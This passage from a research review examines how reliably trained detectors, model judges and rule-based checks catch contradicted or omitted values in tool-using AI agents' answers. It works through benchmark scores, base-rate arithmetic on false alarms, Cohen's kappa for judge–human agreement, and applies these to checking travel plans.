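| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 64.72 | 59.26 | 93.56 |
| Kimi 2.6 | none, instructions only | 67.84 | 56.07 | 65.90 |
| GPT-4o | none, instructions only | 65.79 | 50.99 | 64.95 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | errors planted in another tool-use collection | 47.26 | 57.24 | 55.96 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth, errors in answers based on documents | 44.28 | 22.09 | 72.00 |

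A 2-billion-parameter model trained on ToolHACE beat much larger general-purpose models. The same small model was far worse at locating errors when trained on other data, although the version trained on another tool-use dataset still beat GPT-4o on contradictions. Contradicted values were the hardest type of error for the best detector to locate, and they are also the type that matters most for departure times and fares.

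The paper's text and its results table conflict in two places, and the table is more reliable. According to the text, worked examples sharply reduced the general-purpose models' span scores. In the table, GPT-4o's score rose slightly, from 65.8 to 66.1, Kimi 2.6's fell by less than a point, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell by two points. The text also describes detection of omissions as weak even after training, but the table gives the trained Qwen model an F1 of 93.3 for omissions, compared with 57.2 for GPT-4o.

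The span scores cover only answers with errors whose type the detector identified correctly, so they leave out errors it missed and false alarms on correct answers. This explains why the trained Qwen model's span F1 fell only from 79.0 to 73.8 on a Russian test set, while its average response-level F1 fell from 95.4 to 46.6 and its score for omissions fell from 93.3 to 0.8. The detector often failed to recognise the type of error in Russian, but when it succeeded, it could still mark the incorrect words.

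The English scores may also overstate performance on real plans, because the same procedures produced the training and test errors. Ivanov and colleagues give no separate score for errors that models made on their own.

### Errors that small models made on their own

The researchers did collect such errors. They gave 2,500 ToolACE dialogues, including tool returns, to four open models with between 2 and 26 billion parameters and kept 9,163 usable answers. They later compared the planted errors with 2,155 answers containing natural ones. Their description of the collection implies that the 2,155 come from the 9,163, though they don't say so.

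If so, about 24% of the answers had an error. Contradictions were the main error in 14.2% of those, or about 3% of all answers. Omissions were more common, at about 8% of all answers. These rates are per answer, for small models given a simple request, so they don't measure how often a current AI travel agent misstates a fare.

Even these shares are uncertain because of how answers were selected for review. Two model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.7, read every answer. GPT-4o then reviewed all the answers that both had flagged, but only a random 15% of those on which they disagreed. If each judge independently caught 70% of the errors, both would flag 49% of the errors and exactly one would flag another 42%. Reviewing 15% of that second group would add about 6% of all errors. The final count would include at most 55% of the errors, and the true rate would be much higher than 24%.

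Other features of the method could also inflate the count. The judges saw only the first 2,500 characters of each tool return, so a correct value that appeared later could look invented. GPT-4o, the arbiter, was weak at judging contradictions, with a response-level F1 of 55 on that category in the ToolHACE test. The judges' instructions also defined "missing tool" as unsupported facts instead of impossible actions, which makes that label harder to distinguish from overgeneration.

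### Why most flags can be wrong

Errors make up more than half of the ToolHACE test set. They should be much rarer in real plans, so a larger share of a detector's flags would be false alarms even if the detector worked just as well.

In an invented example, a travel company checks 1,000 values, of which 30 are wrong. Its detector catches 90% of the wrong values and flags 5% of the correct ones.

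- It correctly flags 27 values (30 × 0.90).
- It wrongly flags about 48.5 (970 × 0.05).
- Only 27 of its 75.5 flags are right, or about 36%.

If half of the values had been wrong, 95% of the same detector's flags would have been right, and its F1 would have been 92 instead of 51. In a plan with 30 values, the detector raises on average about 1.5 false alarms and less than one correct flag. Catching the 10% of errors it misses would barely improve that ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make about 85% of the flags right.

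Published false-alarm rates are close to the one invented for the example. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares model judges with people on claims from AI search answers. In one sample, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one, and each raised three to five false alarms on the 55 supported claims. At those false-alarm rates, a judge that caught all 30 wrong values in the example would be right in only about 25% to 36% of its flags. However, the sample was balanced between claims Gemini had judged supported and claims it had judged unsupported. If Gemini flags fewer than half of the claims in ordinary use, its real false-alarm rate is lower than the sample suggests, and it misses a larger share of unsupported claims.

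Rule-based checkers have the same problem. In NumTrace, the analyst checked a sample of the values that Zhu and colleagues' program had rejected and found that most were correct.

### How often model judges agree with people

Most studies report how often a judge's verdict matches a person's, which can be misleading when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small Llama model to compare a chatbot's answers with its tool output. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 90% of 71 question–answer pairs. But between 91.5% and 93.6% of the answers were faithful, so a judge that passed everything would have done at least as well. In *TraceDance* (2026), which grades agents' behaviour more broadly, a panel of judges agreed with people 81.0% of the time, while a judge that failed every response would have agreed 83.3% of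 the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each grader passes an answer, then

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared a model judge with a rule on 1,917 answers to questions about software. The rule accepted an answer if every file name, identifier and number in it appeared in a tool return. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%, so they would agree on about 75.4% by chance (0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754). The rule and the judge actually agreed on 77.6%, which gives a kappa of only 0.09. The kappa is low partly because the rule passes any refusal, since a refusal contains nothing to look up.

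Other judges do well by this measure. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the individual claims in 300 analyses by GPT-5.4 and agreed with a human annotator 98.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. The annotator had a reference answer for each question, but a traveller's request doesn't come with one. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *EVIDENT* (2026) reports kappas of 0.82 to 0.87 for three judges. The judges disagreed with people more often about whether the agent had used the right evidence than about whether it had completed the task.

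Perez's neighbourhood questions are closer to travel. The judge there agreed with a human annotator 85.0% of the time, similar to the 82% raw agreement of DiDi's automatic grader. Kappa was 0.685 overall and ranged from 0.62 for Paris to 0.77 for Hanoi. Perez's judge was better at comparing systems than at grading single answers. It ranked the tested configurations by error rate in nearly the same order as the annotator did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A company could therefore use such a judge to choose between two planners, even if it didn't trust the judge's verdict on a particular museum visit.

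Small error rates per sentence also add up over a plan. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with an annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset. At those rates, the judge and annotator would disagree on three or four sentences in a 30-sentence itinerary.

#### Planted errors in full traces

Judges have more trouble when they must read a whole trace. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took recorded agent runs and planted errors in the plans, tool calls and readings of tool results. In one run, the tool returned an author's ID as 5, but the altered trace gave it as 8. They then asked 14 models which traces contained an error. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing.

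The models caught 83.9% of the misread tool results on average, much higher than those accuracies. But half of the traces were clean and recall across error types was about 80%, so accuracies this low imply that the models also flagged more than 40% of the clean traces. Some of the Chinese results may reflect faulty test data, since only 84% of the planted errors in Chinese agent runs passed a human check.

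Training helped less than it did in ToolHACE. Two Qwen models improved on Qiu and colleagues' own test after training but got worse on agent runs from another dataset. Across the 14 models, accuracy on planted errors correlated only weakly with accuracy on natural ones (0.17), although the correlation for recall was 0.87.

Using a larger judge doesn't necessarily help. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that grade tool calls, which is a separate task from checking reported values. On difficult requests without a reference answer, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% against a rule-based standard, regardless of size.

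#### Paraphrases and mistakes by people

A main reason to use model judges is that they can interpret paraphrases, but this is also a weakness of theirs. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol checked whether answers contained required facts. It never credited a fact that most annotators rejected, but it missed a third of the facts they accepted, typically because the answer paraphrased them. The paper's table shows that the 14.2% miss rate given in the text is a share of all the facts checked, including those the annotators rejected.

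Some disagreements between a judge and human annotators come from errors in the annotations. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an audit of a GPT-5.5 judge for customer support. In 40 answers, the judge correctly found missing information that the annotators had overlooked. In another 70, the annotators reported errors because their software garbled the currency symbols. Anyone validating a judge on travel plans should therefore inspect a sample of the disagreements before counting them as the judge's errors.

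### What to give to rules and what to models

A rule is usually more reliable than a model judge when a program can read the exact data. In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed checks on the state of the software matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. The judge often had to infer the result from a partial view of the screen.

In a travel plan, rules should check departure times, fares, opening hours, durations and totals. They should also check the day, travel mode and number of people if the tool returns label them. A rule can also determine whether the agent made a call it claims to have made. A model should judge phrases that no field covers, such as "plenty of time" or "a short walk", and whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a result.

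Some claims need both a model and code to check them. For "we'll take the metro across town, a little over twenty minutes", a model can extract the route, mode and approximate duration, and code can then compare them with the route tool's record. How to check for an omission depends on where the tool returned the information. A rule can compare the last entry time with the planned arrival if the tool returns that time in its own field, but if the restriction appears only in a paragraph of visitor information, a model has to find it and judge whether it affects this traveller.

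Running the rules first also makes the model's flags more likely to be right. Suppose rules settle 900 of the 1,000 values in the invented example, and the remaining 100 claims contain 15 errors. A detector with the same 90% and 5% rates would raise about 18 flags, and 76% of them would be right.

When a detector flags a claim, the harness can make the agent quote the full record behind it or repeat the tool call, and warn the traveller only if the conflict remains. A false alarm then adds a few seconds of computing, so the developer can accept more of them on fares and connections, where a missed error is expensive.
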